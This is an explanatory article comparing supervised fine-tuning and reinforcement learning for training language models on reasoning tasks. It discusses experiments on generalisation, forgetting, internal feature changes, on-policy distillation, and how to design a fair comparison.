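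Another of their results suggests that the choice of problems matters. Leaving out the problems that the model never solved during RL improved general reasoning, even though it reduced the SFT data to about 10,000 responses. GRPO ignores such problems automatically. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, proposes filtering SFT data to narrow the gap with RL. According to Hou and colleagues, the paper attributes part of RL's advantage to implicitly selecting problems of medium difficulty.

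### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues argue that more responses help because they contain more of the less common ways to solve a problem. A Qwen model labelled the methods in each response, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, and identified 138. The data from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods with one response per problem and 132 with eight. But the researchers counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times, so a dataset eight times as large was almost bound to cover more.

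A second, more informative experiment compared a model trained only on responses that used common methods with one trained on the full range. The first model used rare methods in 40 correct responses on MMLU-Pro, and the second in 108. Including rare methods in the training data thus made the model use them more often and more successfully. But the experiment did not compare overall scores, so it can't show how much of the five-point gain from adding more responses came from rare methods.

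Hou and colleagues also proved a result for a very small transformer that can solve each problem by any of $K$ methods, only one of which works in the test. The model is almost always right if that method makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the SFT data (about 22% with 100 methods), but is right at most half the time if it makes up $1/K$ or less (1% with 100 methods). RL in this setting learns all the correct methods equally well.

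The theorem explains the value of balance better than the value of quantity. A larger sample from the same source contains more examples of each method, but on average each method's share stays the same. The assumption of balanced RL is also generous, since Yue and colleagues found evidence that RLVR can make a model lose some of its rarer solutions.

Another theoretical paper, *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about quantity. It finds that SFT works best with a few challenging examples and that too many can weaken what the model learned in pretraining, whereas RL keeps improving with more data. Hou and colleagues saw no such harm when training on up to 138,000 responses. Most of their successful data came from a model closely related to the one they were training, which may have made the extra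 examples less disruptive.

### When an algorithm produces the data

The table gives strong evidence that the source of the responses matters. With the same loss and about 138,000 responses to the same problems, SFT scored 43.7 when trained on text from the RL-trained model and 36.7 when trained on text from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The first score differed from RL's by 0.1 points.

This result doesn't prove that data matters most, because the better dataset exists only thanks to an earlier RL run. That run found which kinds of solution earn a reward and made them more common, and SFT then copied the result. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on what RL has found, but not that SFT could have found it. Using SFT this way also saves no compute, because the developer has to do both runs, and the RL-trained model would exist without the SFT run.

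Whether the data or the algorithm matters more is therefore ambiguous when an algorithm writes the data. The immediate cause of the model's behaviour is the text, because SFT on suitable responses is enough to reproduce most of RL's benefit, but the original cause is whatever produced the text, as with the goblin examples in GPT-5.5's training data. The same argument applies to RL, because its rollouts depend on the base model and any earlier SFT.

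Hou and colleagues did not test SFT on the original model's own correct responses, which would have separated the effect of RL from the effect of training on text the model was already likely to write. If SFT on those responses also scored close to 43.8, the benefit would come mainly from using such text.

### Rejection sampling and forgetting

Training a model on its own correct responses is a form of rejection sampling in which an answer checker, instead of a reward model, chooses which responses to keep. If the developer does this once, it looks like ordinary SFT. If the model generates new responses after every update, the method is a simple RL algorithm in which correct responses have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones have an advantage of 0.

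SFT on someone else's text differs from RL mainly in how much an unlikely response can influence the model. Jiang and colleagues write the SFT update as an RL update in which the demonstration $y^\star$ earns a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x)$. A response that the model would write once in 1,000 attempts gets a weight of 1,000, which exactly offsets its rarity. With an ordinary reward, RL can reinforce such a response only when the model writes it. SFT can therefore move a model much further from its original behaviour.

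Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget when they learn a new task through SFT or GRPO. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested unrelated abilities. They varied the settings across dozens of SFT and GRPO runs so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost much more.

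Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own responses and makes wrong ones less likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a method with only the first (repeated rejection sampling) and one with only the second (SimPO, with wrong responses from another model). Rejection sampling behaved like GRPO and SimPO behaved like SFT, so GRPO's advantage came from using the model's own responses rather than from making wrong ones less likely.

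They explain this with a property of rejection sampling. Let $p$ be a model's distribution over responses, and let $R$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Keeping only the correct samples gives the distribution

$$q^* = \arg\min_q D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[R(y)] = 1$$

Among all distributions that are always correct, the one produced by rejection sampling is the closest to the original model's. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time, by geometry 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Rejection sampling produces 75% algebra and 25% geometry, with a KL divergence from the original of $\log 2.5$, or about 0.92. SFT on demonstrations that all use geometry also makes the model always correct, but the divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.30.

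Divergence from the original model on the new task predicted forgetting fairly well in the language models (R² = 0.71) and very well in a small image classifier (R² = 0.96). The researchers measured divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, though in the classifier both directions predicted forgetting almost equally well. Huan and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter models also fit the pattern. On IFEval prompts, the model trained with RL diverged from the base model by 0.019, and one of the SFT models diverged by 0.283.

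SFT also did better than RL in one experiment with the classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it to recognise digits and clothes, then to tell whether a digit was odd or even, accepting any even digit as the label for an even one. SFT with arbitrary labels made the classifier forget more about clothes than RL did. But when they calculated which correct labels would change its output least and used those for SFT, it forgot less than with RL. SFT on data from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting.

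These results suggest that RL resists forgetting because of the data it trains on. But nobody knows how to calculate which set of correct responses would disrupt a large language model least. RL and rejection sampling get close to that set without calculating it, because they start from what the model already writes.

### Different changes inside the model

The April 2026 study *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, by Shi, Han and colleagues, compared how SFT and RL change a model internally. The researchers trained two Qwen models with each method, using the same dataset. Qwen2.5-7B scored similarly on MATH-500, a mathematics test, after SFT (69.2%) and RL (71.4%). But on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT and only to 76.1% after RL.

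They then used a sparse crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features. For each feature, they compared its strength $w$ in the trained and base models:

$$\frac{w_{\text{trained}}}{w_{\text{base}} + w_{\text{trained}}}$$

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the trained model. Most features were close to 0.5 after either method. But SFT quickly added many specialised features, which then hardly changed, while RL changed fewer and kept adjusting them throughout training.

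Shi and colleagues also looked for features that were more active after RL on questions that only the RL model answered correctly, and kept those that appeared across all the tasks. Disabling these features made the RL model generalise much worse. Strengthening them in the base model improved its answers, even on tasks not used to find them. This suggests that RL made better use of features the base model already had.

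The study is good evidence that the two training recipes change a model in different ways, but weaker evidence that the loss is responsible. The researchers describe SFT as copying a teacher's full reasoning, whereas in RL the model writes its own, so the training text probably differed as well as the method. Using a crosscoder to compare an RL model with a model trained by SFT on the RL model's responses would show whether the specialised features come from SFT or from unfamiliar text.

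### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation takes the text from the student, as RL does, and the guidance from a teacher, as SFT often does. The student writes a response, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given each token, as in some recent frontier recipes and in Askin and colleagues' experiment with a misaligned teacher. A common loss is the reverse KL divergence between student $\pi_\theta$ and teacher $\pi_T$:

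$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that on-policy distillation, as usually implemented, is equivalent to a policy-gradient method. Each token in effect receives a reward of $\log \pi_T - \log \pi_\theta$, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the reward is about +1.4. If the teacher gives it 1%, the reward is about −2.3. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also treats the method as optimising a reward derived from the teacher. The method is therefore reinforcement learning in form, but the teacher provides a target for every token, which is far more information than one score per response.

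The quality of the reward is limited by how well the teacher judges text it did not write. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* reports that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable further into the student's response.

*RL Starts before RL* (2026) distinguishes which model writes the text from which loss compares the student with the teacher, two choices that the terms SFT and RL tend to conflate. Reverse KL mainly penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not, while forward KL mainly penalises it for being unlikely to write what the teacher would. A student with unlimited capacity would minimise either loss by copying the teacher exactly, so any difference in their results comes from the limits of real models and training.

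In one experiment from *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), small Qwen models learned from their own text with the same teacher but different losses. The model trained with reverse KL initially scored about 45% on MATH-500, compared with 40% for the one trained with forward KL. During later training with GRPO, the reverse KL model fell to about 36% and the forward KL model rose to about 45%. The paper attributes this to reverse KL making the student's responses less varied, which left GRPO less to explore. The source of the text was the same in both cases, so the result supports the view that the algorithm matters, although the advantage of forward KL appeared only during GRPO.

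### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A test of SFT against RL should hold four things fixed: the prompts, the source of the responses, the number of responses and the compute. Chu and colleagues matched compute but not the text. Huan and colleagues matched the prompts, but a larger model wrote the SFT responses. Hou and colleagues matched the prompts, the number of responses and roughly the compute used for updates. But their best SFT data came from a finished RL model, while RL used responses from a model that was still improving. They also did not count the compute for that RL run as part of SFT's total.

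Researchers could match the training conditions more closely by saving every rollout from an RL run and training a second copy of the base model on the same responses, in the same order, with the SFT loss. The prompts, text, number of responses and compute for updates would then be identical. But the two copies would diverge after the first few updates, and the second copy would no longer be likely to write the saved responses itself. An experiment therefore can't both give the two methods the same text and let each model learn from its own responses.

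Two kinds of comparison are therefore necessary. Training with each loss on identical text shows which one makes better use of a dataset the developer already has. A developer who has only a base model, a set of problems and a way to check answers needs to know which procedure produces the best model for a given total cost. For SFT, that total must include the cost of producing its data, along with any RL used to produce it.
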